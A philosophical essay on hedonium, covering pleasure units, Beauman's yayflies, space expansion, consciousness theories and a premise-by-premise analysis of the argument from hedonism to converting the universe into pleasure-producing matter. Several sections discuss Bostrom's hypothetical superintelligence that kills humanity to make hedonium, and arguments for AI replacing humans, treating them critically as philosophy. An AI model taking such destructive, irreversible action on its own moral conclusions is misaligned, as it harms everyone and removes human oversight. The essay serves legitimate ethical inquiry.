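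In a reply to Shulman, the philosopher Simon Knutsson (2017) objects that it is unclear what a hedon is. He compares Shulman's question with asking whether fear or pride is more energy-efficient. We could name the units "fearons" and "pridons", but nobody could work out how many of each a joule would produce without first knowing what the units were. One proposal in the literature is to define a hedon as the smallest difference in pleasure that someone can notice. Suppose that a person notices ten steps between feeling neutral and feeling mildly pleased, and that an engineer builds a mind that notices a thousand between the same two states. By this measure, the new mind gets a hundred times as much pleasure from being mildly pleased. Knutsson remarks that this may strike some of us as cheating.

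In *The Unity and Commensurability of Pleasures and Pains*, Ole Martin Moen argues that pleasure and pain are opposite sides of a single dimension along which experiences vary, much as hot and cold are. If so, it makes sense to put both on one scale. But equal amounts of pleasure and pain on that scale could still take different amounts of resources to produce, just as warming a room by ten degrees can take a quite different amount of energy from cooling it by ten degrees.

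Knutsson also points out that H and D leave out the cost of inventing and building the hardware. Even if hedonium and dolorium were equally efficient once built, one might be much easier to make. Shulman says the symmetry seems to hold if we use data such as agents' choices, but does not explain how the choices of humans or animals could reveal the efficiency of hardware that does not exist.

In the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the “evolutionary asymmetry objection” against suffering-focused ethics*, Magnus Vinding doubts that pleasure is the opposite of pain. Vinding suggests that we may be driven by cravings and needs, and that what we call pleasure is relief from them. On this view, which resembles that of Epicurus, no experience is better than being completely undisturbed. Hedonium would then consist of undisturbed minds, and creating a thousand of them might be no better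 than creating none. Vinding reports that some experienced meditators have reached similar conclusions by examining their own states of bliss. Other people examine their own pleasures and become sure that they are more than relief, and it is hard to see how introspection could settle the disagreement.

Someone who hopes to fill a galaxy with hedonium needs H to be high, but it need not equal D. D matters mainly if things might go wrong. Suppose a project has a 99% chance of producing hedonium and a 1% chance of producing the same amount of dolorium by mistake. If H = D, the expected result is 98% as good as certain success. If D were 200 times H, the expected result would be worse than doing nothing, since 0.99 − (0.01 × 200) = −1.01. Knutsson's doubt about units is a deeper problem, because without units it means nothing to say that H is high.

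### Yayflies

Ned Beauman's novel *Venomous Lumpsucker* describes something close to hedonium made from living animals. A character modifies a type of gall gnat to create the "yayfly", an insect bred for joy. The larvae eat kelp for several days and then pupate. The adults emerge already pregnant, lay hundreds of eggs, and spend their last few hours flying towards the horizon in ecstasy. They have no mouths and cannot search for food or avoid predators, because their creator removed these abilities to make room for more pleasure. The ecstasy damages their brains, but they die before the damage can make them suffer.

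In *Yayflies and Rebugnant Conclusions* (2025), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel uses these insects to test utilitarianism. He compares using resources to keep one human alive with using the same resources for a yayfly farm, and he assumes the following:

- There is a 1 in 1,000 chance that yayflies are sentient.
- The farm produces 100 million flies a day. At a thousandth of a gram each, they would weigh 100 kilograms in total, about as much as a large person.
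- The farm runs for 100,000 days, which Schwitzgebel uses as a rounded-up human lifespan.
- A sentient yayfly gets one millionth of the pleasure in an average human lifetime.

The expected pleasure, measured in human lifetimes, is

1/1,000 × 100,000,000 × 100,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 10,000

Schwitzgebel gives the answer as a thousand, but it should be ten thousand, which strengthens his point. He assumes a lifespan of 100,000 days, or about 274 years. With a more realistic 30,000 days, or about 82 years, the farm would still produce an expected 3,000 lifetimes' worth of pleasure. With his original figures, the farm's expected pleasure exceeds the human's unless the chance that yayflies are sentient is below one in ten million.

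Schwitzgebel's last assumption is less cautious than it looks, because it implies that a sentient yayfly gets roughly as much pleasure per hour as a human does. A human lifetime of 100,000 days contains 2.4 million hours, so a millionth of its pleasure is what an average person gets in 2.4 hours. An adult yayfly lives for a few hours.

That might be reasonable for an insect in ecstasy if only the intensity of its pleasure matters. But Philip Trammell's *Experience size* (2024) argues that experiences also differ in size. Warmth all over the body seems to be a bigger experience than equally pleasant warmth in one hand, and Trammell thinks that a bigger pleasure adds more to welfare. A fruit fly's brain has about 140,000 neurons and a human's has about 86 billion, some 600,000 times as many. Suppose that a yayfly's brain is like a fruit fly's, and that the size of an experience is proportional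 to the number of neurons. The farm's expected output then falls from 10,000 lifetimes to about a sixtieth of one, which is less than the human's unless the flies' pleasure is at least 60 times as intense as a person's. Nobody knows whether size works like this, but the result of Schwitzgebel's comparison depends heavily on the answer.

One of Beauman's characters suggests simulating a yayfly on a computer instead of using real insects, and raising the intensity of its pleasure by a "trillion trillion trillion trillion". Schwitzgebel comments that this would be hedonium. If intensity were a number that a programmer could increase at will, one small computer could hold more pleasure than all of human history. However, typing a larger number into a program does not obviously make anything feel better. The programmer would first have to know what intensity is in a brain.

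The philosopher Jeff Sebo calls the preference for huge numbers of happy insects over billions of happy people the "rebugnant conclusion". The name is a pun on Derek Parfit's repugnant conclusion, that a large enough population of people whose lives are barely worth living would be better than a smaller population with excellent lives. Sebo finds the insect version strange, but expects morality to become stranger as we accept how large and varied the moral community is. He also argues that it gives us no reason to get rid of people soon, because most wild insects die young and they probably suffer a great deal in total, so they would need humans to help them.

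A reader commenting on Schwitzgebel's post objects that rejecting utilitarianism is not enough to avoid the conclusion. Anyone who thinks that pleasure is good for those who have it, that promoting welfare is important, and that more welfare is always better also seems committed to creating the insects. The objection holds if "more welfare" includes the welfare of beings who would not otherwise exist. Someone with a person-affecting view can agree that a yayfly's joy is good for the yayfly and still see no reason to create the yayfly.

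### Perfect bliss or many mediocre experiences

Hedonium produces the largest total of pleasure, which, as Knutsson notes, need not come from the most intense experiences. If it takes ten times as much energy to make a pleasure twice as intense, the same energy could produce ten of the weaker pleasures, which would add up to five times as much pleasure as the one stronger pleasure.

Trammell applied this idea to space travel in *The potatium shockwave* (2019). The title presumably alludes to Parfit's picture of lives with nothing better than muzak and potatoes. Trammell considers self-replicating robots that spread through the universe and turn planets into pleasurable experience. He assumes that each further improvement to a planet takes more resources than the last. To produce the most pleasure, the robots should then create a mixture of mediocre experiences and use the resources they save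 to reach more planets.

An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a robot takes 25 years to travel from one planet to the next, and a perfected planet yields 100 units of pleasure. Getting 25 units from a planet takes 6.25 years of work, getting 50 takes 25 years, and getting all 100 takes 100 years, so doubling the yield takes four times as long. In 1,000 years the robot could achieve the following.

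| Pleasure per planet | Years per planet, with travel | Planets | Total pleasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 31.25 | 32 | 800 |
| 50 | 50 | 20 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 125 | 8 | 800 |

The robot does best by leaving each planet half finished. It would spend too much of its time travelling if it left sooner, and too much on the last, hardest improvements if it stayed longer. Robots that copy themselves have even more reason to hurry, because a delay on one planet also delays all the copies they would make later.

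This works only while there are more planets to reach. If the robot in the example could reach only eight, it would have half-finished all of them after 400 years, for a total of 400 units. Perfecting each one would bring the total to 800. Trammell similarly says that expansion brings diminishing returns over a finite period, so the robots should generally aim for something closer to perfection.

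The real universe seems to be limited in this way. In a post on his blog, Reflective Disequilibrium (2012), Shulman points out that distant galaxies are moving away from us ever faster, so only those within a few billion light years are potentially reachable. He imagines two civilisations competing for them. The Eudaimonians want to create happy people, and the Locusts want only to spread. Shulman argues that the Locusts would gain almost no advantage from devoting nothing to happiness, because the Eudaimonians could spread almost exactly as fast and wait until later to create happy people. Their probes would only need to carry some extra instructions, which might slow them by a trillionth. By the time the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light year behind.

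If that is right, makers of hedonium could claim every planet they could reach and perfect them all afterwards, without having to choose between speed and quality. In the comments, the economist Robin Hanson agreed this could work, but said it would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience. Another commenter worried that the probes might themselves be sentient and suffer on the way, perhaps "starving" whenever they ran out of energy. Shulman thought any such suffering would be small next to the happiness at the end, because probes need most of their mass for fuel, propulsion and shielding, leaving little room for computation.

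Trammell's argument still matters after expansion ends, because energy remains limited. If intense pleasure takes disproportionately more energy than mild pleasure, a civilisation that wanted the most total pleasure would make a very large number of mildly pleased minds. Those minds would by definition be hedonium, although few people picture it that way. Nobody knows how quickly the energy required rises with intensity. In the experiments on rats, a tiny amount of an opioid in the right part of the brain tripled the signs of "liking", which suggests that some increases in pleasure may take little extra energy, at least in a brain that already exists.

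### Could anyone make hedonium?

To make hedonium, someone would have to know which parts of a mind are necessary for pleasure. Bostrom suggests that a designer might keep only the reward circuits and drop memory, perception and language. Theories of consciousness differ on whether anything would still feel pleasure without them.

According to global workspace theory, a mental state is conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised systems, such as those for memory, planning and speech. If the designer removed those systems, nothing would receive the broadcast, and the reward circuits might run without any feeling. Higher-order theorists hold that a state is conscious when the mind represents itself as being in that state. Hedonium would then need some awareness of its own pleasure, but might not need much else. According to integrated information theory, consciousness depends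 on how the physical parts of a system affect one another, and software makes no difference. Supporters of this theory think that an ordinary digital computer could simulate a happy brain perfectly and feel nothing. They also accept that some very simple physical systems could be conscious, so a simple form of hedonium might be possible in the right hardware. Other researchers think that only living things can be conscious. If they are right, yayflies would be a better model for hedonium than computers.

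The hedonic hotspot that Murata and Berridge found may only amplify pleasure. If so, a machine that copied only hotspots of this kind would have no pleasure to amplify.

Illusionists about consciousness are more hopeful. They accept that burning a finger hurts, but deny that the pain has a private, indescribable essence beyond what the brain does. If they are right, a scientist who fully understood what the brain does during pleasure would have nothing left to explain, and could make pleasure by building something that does the same. One illusionist has proposed a small research project to do this, while putting the chance that illusionism is true at only about 60%. The researchers would first study what happens in the brain when people judge that they are enjoying something, then decide which of those processes matter morally. For example, laughter often accompanies human pleasure, but the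 fact that many animals never laugh is little reason to think their pleasure is worthless.

Critics of illusionism would say that such a project could produce only an imitation. The researchers might copy everything that accompanies pleasure in a human brain and still not know whether their machine felt anything. Illusionists would find it hard to decide how much of this a machine needs before it counts as having pleasure. A few lines of code can make a program seek a signal and print "I feel wonderful", but most illusionists would not call that pleasure. Anyone trying to make hedonium has a reason to strip the mind down until it is barely complex enough to count, and mistakes are most likely near that threshold.

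Someone who maximizes expected pleasure could choose to build minds that are probably not conscious. Suppose a full simulation of a happy human brain has a 90% chance of being conscious, while a stripped-down mind has a 1% chance but, if conscious, would produce 1,000 times as much pleasure from the same energy. The expected totals are 0.9 and 10, so the maximizer would fill the available space with stripped-down minds, despite a 99% chance that they would feel nothing.

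Most experts who have thought about conscious computers believe they are possible. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) surveyed 67 people, including philosophers, AI researchers and professional forecasters, in February and March 2025. It defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience. The median respondent gave a 90% chance that digital minds are possible in principle, a 20% chance that someone would create one by 2030, and a 65% chance by 2100. Many expected the number of digital minds to grow quickly. Median estimates suggested that if the first one was a machine learning system created by 2040, digital minds could together have as much capacity for welfare as a billion humans within five years.

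These figures are probably higher than experts in general would give, because Caviola and Saad recruited many respondents from groups that already take digital minds seriously. The respondents were also much less confident that digital minds would be happy. They leaned only slightly towards expecting more good experiences than bad ones, and some feared that AI systems would suffer during training. Most doubted that super-beneficiaries, which the survey defined as minds with over 1,000 times a human's capacity for welfare, would contribute much to the total within ten years of the first digital mind.

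The survey gives little direct evidence about hedonium. Respondents thought brain simulations were the systems most likely to be capable of experience, but these keep most of what a maker of hedonium would want to remove. Caviola and Saad also told respondents to ignore minds with a much smaller capacity for welfare than a typical human, which excluded anything like a simulated yayfly. They did this because people disagree so widely about how to think about enormous populations of such minds.

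## The argument from hedonism to hedonium, premise by premise

The best-known case for making hedonium appears in *Superintelligence*, Bostrom's book about the dangers of AI. Bostrom asks what goals people should give a machine far more intelligent than they are. One option is to tell it to do whatever is morally right and let it work out what that is, since philosophers have never agreed. In a passage that Häggström (2014) quotes in *Superintelligence odds and ends II*, Bostrom writes that if the machine discovers that total hedonic utilitarianism is true, it might convert the accessible universe into hedonium. Human brains, even simulated ones, are not the most efficient way of producing pleasure, so "a likely consequence is that we all die".

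This AI takes people apart because their bodies contain matter and use energy that could produce more pleasure in another form. It has no ill will toward humans and has not malfunctioned.

The story assumes that there are moral truths and that a sufficiently intelligent machine could discover them. If the AI starts with some other goal, such as making paperclips, the story must also assume that the AI would do what is right once it knew what that was. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, points out that philosophers dispute all of these assumptions, and doubts that they are all true. Bostrom's AI doesn't need the last assumption, because its makers have already told it to act on whatever morality it finds. They could also tell it to shut itself down if it finds none.

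The moral argument itself does not require an AI. Anyone with enough power could reason as follows.

1. Only pleasure is good in itself, and only pain is bad in itself.
2. The value of a pleasure does not depend on its belonging to a life.
3. The pleasure of beings we could create counts as much as the pleasure of beings who already exist.
4. More pleasure is always better, without limit.
5. Hedonium yields more pleasure than human life does from the same resources.
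6. We ought to bring about the best outcome, whatever we destroy on the way.
7. So we ought to turn everything we can reach into hedonium, including ourselves.

Hedonism supplies little of this argument. It is a view about what makes a life go well, and it must be combined with welfarism to reach the claim that only pleasure is good in itself. The rest of the argument concerns who counts, how to add up what is good for them, what technology can do, and whether we may kill people to improve the world. A hedonist could reject any of the six premises, including the one about pleasure. The judge who thinks the world is better when murderers suffer is a hedonist who rejects that premise.

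### Only pleasure is good in itself

Few people need an argument that pleasure is good. Someone enjoying a warm bath on a cold night does not have to ask what the enjoyment is for. *Analytic Hedonism and Observable Moral Facts*, an essay on utilitarianism.net, makes the stronger claim that some kinds of conscious experience are good or bad by definition. On this view, their value depends on their internal properties, not on what they help to cause.

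Even if the essay is right about pleasure, it needs more argument to show that nothing else is good. A physicist who thinks that understanding the universe is good in itself may be mistaken, but does not seem to have misunderstood the word "good". Objective list theorists agree with the physicist, but they have to explain how knowledge or friendship can make a person's life better even when the person gets no enjoyment from it, and how much pleasure is worth giving up for such goods.

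If they are right, a universe of hedonium would lack most of what is valuable. Humanity might still have to be replaced, however, because a designer could create minds that do better than humans on nearly any list of what is valuable. Shulman and Bostrom imagine digital minds that begin life with extensive moral knowledge and always want to do the right thing, whereas every human adult has done something wrong. Other minds could pursue ever more elaborate projects without getting tired or losing interest. If friendship consists of loyalty, mutual understanding and a shared past, digital minds might have more friends than we do, and know them better and for far longer.

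A defender of human life could reply that we are better off with our faults, because a life needs obstacles and a real chance of failure. Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* considers this objection to the view that humanity should make way for artificial beings with better lives. Shiller grants that an easy life might be happy but meaningless, and answers that artificial beings can be imperfect too. A designer who thought struggle was valuable could give them mountains to climb and make some of them afraid of heights.

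So if pleasure is not the only good, the AI in Bostrom's story should not make hedonium, but it may still have reason to replace us with something else. To avoid that conclusion, an objective list theorist would have to include a good that only human beings can have. It is hard to name such a good without just listing "being human".

### The value of a pleasure does not depend on belonging to a life

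A human pleasure normally belongs to someone with a past and a future, but pleasure in hedonium may not. Bostrom suggests that, besides removing memory and language, an AI could replace frequently repeated computations with a table of stored answers, or let many minds share most of the same machinery. The result might be brief moments of joy, with nobody who remembers the last one or looks forward to the next.

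Hedonists have a good reason to think that this makes no difference. If a man with severe amnesia has a toothache, the fact that he will forget the pain within a minute doesn't make it any less bad. Forgetting doesn't seem to make his enjoyment of an ice cream any less good either. If a pleasure is good because of how it feels, two pleasures that feel exactly alike should be equally good, whatever comes before or after them.

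Many critics of utilitarianism find this way of thinking about pleasure disturbing. Peter Singer described it by comparing sentient beings to containers, where "it does not matter if a receptacle gets broken" as long as its contents can be moved to another without spilling. Chappell argues in *Value Receptacles* that the complaint is fair against some utilitarians but not all.

Chappell imagines a utilitarian who comes across Bob, who is in agony. One kind of utilitarian relieves Bob's agony in order to have as much pleasure and as little pain in the universe as possible, and Bob's being better off is a side effect. Chappell calls this view utility fundamentalism and finds it perverse. On the alternative, which Chappell calls welfarism, pain is bad *because* it is bad for the person who suffers it, and the utilitarian helps Bob for Bob's sake. This goes further than welfarism as defined earlier,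 since it also explains why pleasure and pain matter.

Suppose both utilitarians became convinced that a certain pain was good for Bob in itself. The one who cares about Bob would no longer have a reason to remove it, apart from its effects, but the utility fundamentalist would still want it gone.

A maker of hedonium can agree that we should care about Bob, and not just about his pleasure. They can accept that pleasure matters only because it is good for someone, and say that each tiny mind is someone. A critic could reply that a "someone" must have memories, plans or a sense of self. That would stop the argument if hedonium lacked them, but newborn babies and many animals may lack them too, and most people think it matters whether a baby is in pain. The requirement is especially hard for hedonists to defend, because if only the feeling matters, they have little basis for counting it in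 one kind of mind and not in another.

When many minds share one set of circuits, it may be unclear whether there is one subject, a million or none. Someone who holds that pleasure must be good for somebody has to settle how many subjects there are before counting the pleasure, while a utility fundamentalist can count the pleasure directly, if there is any.

Chappell also considers whether utilitarians treat people as interchangeable. In one example, two people have been poisoned, and Connie has enough antidote for only one. She sees that total welfare will be the same whichever she saves, and she feels as indifferent as if she were choosing between a twenty-dollar bill and two tens. Chappell thinks Connie has made a serious moral mistake, and that she ought to feel torn because each person matters separately.

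The philosopher Seth Lazar objected that nobody could hold the view Chappell is criticising, because total welfare is just the welfare of all the individuals, so anyone who values the total for its own sake must already value theirs. Chappell replies in *Constitutive Instrumentality* (2018) that something can matter merely as part of a larger whole. For example, if you would enjoy a massage of either foot equally, you do not care which foot is rubbed, because you want the pleasure and each foot is only a way of getting it. Connie thinks of the two victims in this way.

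Chappell's own version of utilitarianism gives each person's welfare separate value. *Separate people have independent value* describes this as keeping "commensurability without fungibility", meaning that we can still weigh one person's good against another's but should feel a different loss depending on who is harmed. Although this is an attractive account of how to care about people, it changes what a utilitarian should feel without changing what they should do. An AI that accepted it would still make the hedonium, though it would regret each of the eight billion deaths individually.

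Chappell also proposes in *Value Receptacles* that death is bad partly because it cuts short a person's plans and projects, and this does affect what the AI should do. Suppose a painter has 1,000 units of pleasure ahead of her, and we count leaving her work unfinished as a loss of 200 units. Killing her to make room for someone with 1,100 units would then make things worse, since the gain is only 100. Replacing her with someone who had 1,500 units would make things better. If the replacement were hedonium that produced a hundred times her pleasure, her plans would hardly matter. A strict hedonist, who holds that only pain is bad, can't accept this proposal, because it counts the interruption as bad even if the painter dies painlessly and never learns that her work will go unfinished.

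### The pleasure of possible beings counts equally

There are about eight billion people alive. Bostrom (2003) estimated how many could exist instead if a civilisation used all the energy in our supercluster of galaxies to run simulated minds. If there are 10¹³ stars, each can power 10⁴² operations a second, and a human brain needs 10¹⁷, then the number of minds that could run at once is

10¹³ × 10⁴² ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸

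Every century of delay would therefore prevent about 10³⁸ human lives. If possible people count as much as actual ones, the interests of everyone now alive are negligible by comparison.

The best argument for counting them starts from climate change. Most people think it would be wrong to enrich ourselves and leave a ruined planet to those who live 200 years from now. But our choice of policy affects who meets whom and when they have children, so none of the people living on the ruined planet 200 years from now would have existed if we had chosen otherwise. As long as their lives are worth living, we have not made any of them worse off. If we have still done wrong, it must be because we brought about a future in which people fare worse than other people would have.

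Shiller argues that we can't ignore chances to make the future better. If it is wrong to choose a future with less well-being for a small gain to ourselves, it should be good to choose one with more when we would give up little. It should not matter whether the same individuals would exist in both futures, or even whether the beings in the better one are human. Shiller concludes that, once we can make artificial beings who have much better lives than ours and use resources more efficiently, the decent thing would be to let them succeed us.

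This supports only part of the premise. Shiller compares futures by how well the beings in them live, and someone could accept that comparison without thinking it better to have more happy beings. Hedonium's advantage may come from how many minds it contains. If it consisted of a trillion mildly pleased minds, none better off than an ordinary contented human, the climate argument would not show that we should prefer it to a smaller human population.

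People with person-affecting views reject the premise altogether. Their slogan, from the philosopher Jan Narveson, is that morality is about "making people happy, not making happy people". On this view, failing to make hedonium deprives no one of anything.

The philosopher Ingmar Persson disagrees. In *Inclusive Ethics*, he argues that those who never exist are merely possible beings, and that non-existence is worse for them than a good life would have been. This would let someone with a person-affecting view favour making hedonium for the sake of the hedonium. But *Persson's merely possible persons* finds the argument invalid, and its premises highly problematic even when repaired. Chappell also thinks that we cannot want a merely possible person to exist for that person's sake, because there is no such person. We can want it only for the sake of the world, and this is hard to distinguish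 from the attitude that Chappell criticises in utility fundamentalists.

Rejecting the premise has implications that are hard to accept. Shulman and Bostrom point out that on a strict person-affecting view, we have no reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations, and may have a reason not to if doing so would make people now alive any worse off. Also, if creating a blissful being makes nothing better because the being would not otherwise have existed, then by the same reasoning creating a being in constant agony makes nothing worse, which hardly anyone believes.

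Some philosophers therefore hold an asymmetric view, on which we have strong reasons not to create miserable beings but no reason to create happy ones. This fits most people's judgment that a couple have a reason not to conceive a child they know would live in agony, but do nothing wrong by choosing not to have a happy child. On some versions of the view, however, we must make sure that the future as a whole contains at least as much happiness as suffering. If a great deal of suffering were coming that nobody could prevent, we might then have to make enough hedonium to balance it.

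### A hedonist who would wirehead people but not replace them

A person-affecting hedonist disagrees with Bostrom's AI about whether to change people or replace them. Suppose there are ten people in the world, each with 1,000 units of pleasure still to come. An AI can leave them alone, wirehead them so that each gets 5,000 units, or painlessly kill them and use their resources to make hedonium.

| What the AI does | Pleasure for the ten people | Pleasure for new beings | Total |
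|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves them alone | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 |
| Wireheads them | 50,000 | 0 | 50,000 |
| Replaces them with hedonium | 0 | 10,000,000 | 10,000,000 |

A total hedonic utilitarian goes by the last column and chooses hedonium, while a person-affecting hedonist counts only the pleasure of the ten people and regards replacing them as the worst thing the AI could do. Both think that pleasure is all that makes a life go well, and both prefer wireheading to leaving people alone. Someone who finds wireheading repellent therefore can't rely on a person-affecting view to rule it out.

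This hedonist might also want to use the rest of the universe. Bostrom notes that if some people now alive survive long enough, advanced technology might expand their minds and let them live for what would feel like billions of years. The AI could then use whole galaxies for ten wireheads. To get the most pleasure from those galaxies, it would remove everything in the ten people's minds that did not contribute to their pleasure. Shulman and Bostrom warn that such drastic changes might destroy a person's identity. If so, the person-affecting hedonist must stop before that point, leaving the ten as close to hedonium as anyone can be while remaining the same person.

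The two hedonists' disagreement could also end suddenly if someone makes hedonium despite the objections, because its minds would then be actual rather than merely possible. They would gain more from any given resource than the ten people do, so a person-affecting hedonist who counts everyone's pleasure equally would have to give it to them. Shulman and Bostrom observe that a simple utilitarian facing such beings should hand over everything and let humanity perish once it is no longer useful. The philosopher Nicholas Agar has argued, for much this reason, that we should avoid creating beings with stronger claims than ours. A person-affecting hedonist therefore has grounds to stop the first batch of hedonium, not just to be indifferent to it.

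### More is always better, without limit

If one happy day is good, a second seems to add just as much good. The same seems true of people, since it would be odd to say that one person's happiness adds less to the world because a stranger is happy too. If we accept this, more pleasure always makes the world better, no matter how much there already is.

An opponent might argue that there is a limit to how well one being can fare, or to how good the whole world can be. The two limits lead to very different results.

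Epicurus, who took happiness to be the absence of pain, set a limit of the first kind. He held that once a person has no unmet needs, their pleasure can vary but can't increase, so a feast would only give them a different pleasure.

Knutsson (2017) defends a similar view from personal experience in a paper on negative utilitarianism, the theory that we should only minimise suffering. Knutsson reports never having noticed a feeling that deserved to be called positive, even after major accomplishments, when the main feeling was relief. A visit to a spa may be pleasant compared with an ordinary day of minor discomforts, but on this account it only brings a person closer to neutral. Knutsson does not insist that people who report positive feelings have observed their own experience wrongly, and suspects the disagreement is partly about which experiences to label positive.

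Writing for the Center for Reducing Suffering, Vinding adds that pain is urgent because it is a problem for someone, whereas nobody needs bliss that could exist but doesn't. Failing to create that bliss therefore resembles a victimless crime. This is close to the person-affecting view that possible beings miss nothing, but Vinding also applies it to contented people who already exist. On this view, a man who sits quietly on a bench and wants nothing has no problem that an electrode could solve.

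One objection to the view is that it implies a woman at the happiest moment of her life is no better off than the man on the bench, and that he is no better off than someone in a dreamless sleep. The view also makes it hard to say what a contented person loses by dying painlessly. Epicurus accepted this and taught that death is nothing to us, but most people want to live for more than avoiding discomfort.

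A ceiling on welfare also does not protect humanity from an AI that maximises total welfare. The outcome depends on the score the AI gives the ceiling. Suppose that perfect contentment scores zero and every discomfort scores less. Any human life then has a negative score, and the best possible total is zero, which an empty universe achieves. The AI would make no hedonium, but it would kill everyone. Häggström describes an AI that reaches the same result after discovering that every sentient being always suffers more than it enjoys.

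Now suppose that perfect contentment scores 100. No mind can score more, but the AI can still raise the total by making more minds, and it would make whichever perfectly content minds use the fewest resources. Humans use many, since they need food, company and something to do before they stop wanting things, so the AI would kill us to make room for simpler minds. To avoid both results, an Epicurean must also adopt a person-affecting view or a rule against killing.

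The other kind of limit applies to the world as a whole. *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* distinguishes bounded views, on which there is a maximum to how much value the world can contain, from unbounded views, on which there is none. Of the unbounded views, it treats those on which value grows in proportion to resources as the most plausible. On those views, a future can't be mostly great unless it uses almost all available resources, so a happy humanity that stayed near Earth would achieve almost none of the possible value.

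A bounded view gives a different picture. Suppose that T is the number of happy lives, in trillions, and that the value of the world is

100 × T ÷ (T + 1)

which gets closer and closer to 100 but never reaches it. A human civilisation that produced 19 trillion happy lives would score 95. Hedonium equivalent to a million trillion happy lives would score 99.9999. If value simply grew in proportion to T, hedonium would be over 50,000 times better, but here it is only about 5% better.

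That weakens the argument but doesn't defeat it. An AI that must always choose the best outcome would still kill everyone for a gain of five points. But if killing people counts against an action at all, a gain of five points is much easier to outweigh than an astronomical one. The bounded view also makes the value of human happiness depend heavily on whether aliens exist, which few people would accept. If aliens in another galaxy already had a million trillion happy lives, our own 19 trillion would add about two billionths of a point.

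Some philosophers combine a good whose total value is limited, such as diversity, with one whose value has no limit, such as happiness. Bostrom points out that leaving galaxies unused would still be an enormous loss as long as the value of some important good keeps adding up. To avoid this conclusion, a theory has to limit the value of every good, because any good without a limit will eventually outweigh the rest.

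### Hedonium yields more than human life

Since nobody has built hedonium, there is little evidence about its efficiency. Shulman and Bostrom offer an argument that does not depend on any particular design. They consider minds ranging from the size of an insect's to one with more computing power than all of humanity. If a mind that uses ten times the resources has only five times the welfare, the AI gets the most welfare from huge numbers of tiny minds. If it has twenty times the welfare, the AI should build a few giant ones. Minds of human size would be best only if the relation between resources and welfare changed at just our size, which would be a remarkable coincidence.

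Even if our brains were the right size, much of their structure seems irrelevant to how well we can fare. A large part of the human cortex processes detailed vision, but blind people appear to be just as aware as sighted people.

A critic could answer that the human brain is the only thing we know to produce a rich kind of happiness. The argument makes it likely that something better is possible in principle, but an AI might not be able to find or recognise it. Bostrom's AI takes any shortcut that its own definition of pleasure allows. If that definition were wrong, the AI would kill everyone and fill the universe with machinery that feels nothing.

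Denying the premise removes the AI's reason for killing us, but it does not give the AI a reason to leave us as we are. If human brains were the best possible producers of pleasure, the AI should make as many as it could and wirehead them all. It would have reason to preserve human life in its present form only if ordinary activities produced more pleasure than anything a superintelligent designer could arrange. That is difficult to believe, since our pleasures evolved to help us reproduce.

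The advantage also does not have to be large. An AI that cares only about total pleasure would choose hedonium over humanity even if hedonium were only 1% more efficient at producing it.

### We ought to bring about the best outcome, whatever we destroy

Knowingly choosing the worse of two outcomes can seem irrational. We also accept many policies that harm some people to help others. *The Separateness of Persons Objection* quotes Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, who say that anyone who supports taxing the rich to help people in need agrees that such harm is sometimes justified.

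Killing people is different from taxing them, however. Most people believe that a surgeon may not kill one patient and use the organs to save five others. If the patient has a right that forbids this, so do the eight billion people whom Bostrom's AI would take apart. The case for killing them is arguably weaker than the surgeon's, because the surgeon would save people who are about to die, while the AI would only create beings who would otherwise never exist.

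Knutsson argues that this is a serious problem for utilitarians. The philosopher Dale Jamieson explained in 1984 that utilitarianism seems to allow killing everyone painlessly as long as equally happy people replace them. Knutsson adds the case of a paradise without suffering. If someone could kill its inhabitants and replace them with beings who had slightly more well-being in total, a utilitarian would have to call this right.

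Some utilitarians try to make replacement sound less terrible. The Swedish utilitarian Torbjörn Tännsjö writes that we should be glad to step down for wiser and happier successors, and imagines a night sky in which "each light that twinkles towards you is a blissful robot". Knutsson notes that Tännsjö may have a peaceful and gradual change in mind and has not, as far as Knutsson knows, defended killing anyone to bring it about. In Knutsson's view, killing is least objectionable when it prevents something worse, as when a police officer shoots someone about to commit murder. More happiness for new beings does not seem to be a good enough reason to kill.

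Utilitarians can also say that in practice we do best to follow firm rules against killing, because people who make exceptions usually get them wrong. Knutsson replies that this would not make a killing wrong if it produced the best outcome. It may also be useful for someone powerful to be willing to break the rule when enough is at stake. Bostrom's AI is a clear example, because it makes far fewer mistakes than people do and nobody is strong enough to punish it or refuse to cooperate with it afterwards.

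The political philosopher G. A. Cohen questioned maximising in another way. According to *Cohen-Conservatism revisited* (2008), he held that we should cherish existing valuable things and, within limits, prefer keeping them to replacing them with something even more valuable. For example, parents do not want to exchange their daughter for a more talented girl. Cohen's view would give us a reason to preserve humanity even if hedonium were better.

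Someone in a discussion of this proposal asked what feature of the existing thing could justify the preference, and suggested its actual existence or its connection with our history. If that feature makes the thing more valuable, the replacement may not be better, and even a maximiser should keep the original. If it doesn't, Cohen has to explain why we should care about it. The preference also holds only "within limits", which hedonium might exceed. Someone might refuse to replace a medieval cathedral with one twice as beautiful, but a universe of hedonium could be better than human civilisation by a factor too large to imagine.

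Defenders of rights face the same difficulty about limits. Many of them accept that it would be right to kill one innocent person to save a million. If rights can be overridden when enough is at stake, the amount of pleasure in hedonium might override them. Those who say that rights can never be overridden avoid this problem, but they must let the million die. A more moderate defender can say that killing could be justified only to prevent harm to actual people, and not to create new happiness, which adopts part of a person-affecting view.

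Rights also offer only limited protection. A robot that turns an uninhabited galaxy into hedonium kills nobody, so a rule against killing would still let AI convert almost the entire universe, and Bostrom considers letting it have everything except the Milky Way. On Earth, AI could replace humanity gradually without killing anyone. Shiller opposes forcing replacement on people, and imagines that each human generation could be much smaller than the last, with the final one living comfortably among artificial companions. People might keep the right to have children but choose not to have any.

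Someone who believes in rights but also wants the greatest total pleasure should welcome this. A person-affecting hedonist would see no reason to arrange it, but might not object either, since nobody would be worse off if the last people enjoyed their lives as much as they otherwise would have.

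## Does the conclusion refute hedonism?

Many people who follow the argument from hedonism to hedonium decide that it must have gone wrong somewhere. They can then argue by reductio that hedonism must be false because it implies something unacceptable.

But a hedonist can avoid that conclusion by rejecting one of the argument's other premises. To refute hedonism itself, a critic needs a case in which nobody dies to make room for anyone else, and the only question is which life is better for the one who lives it.

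### Haydn and the oyster

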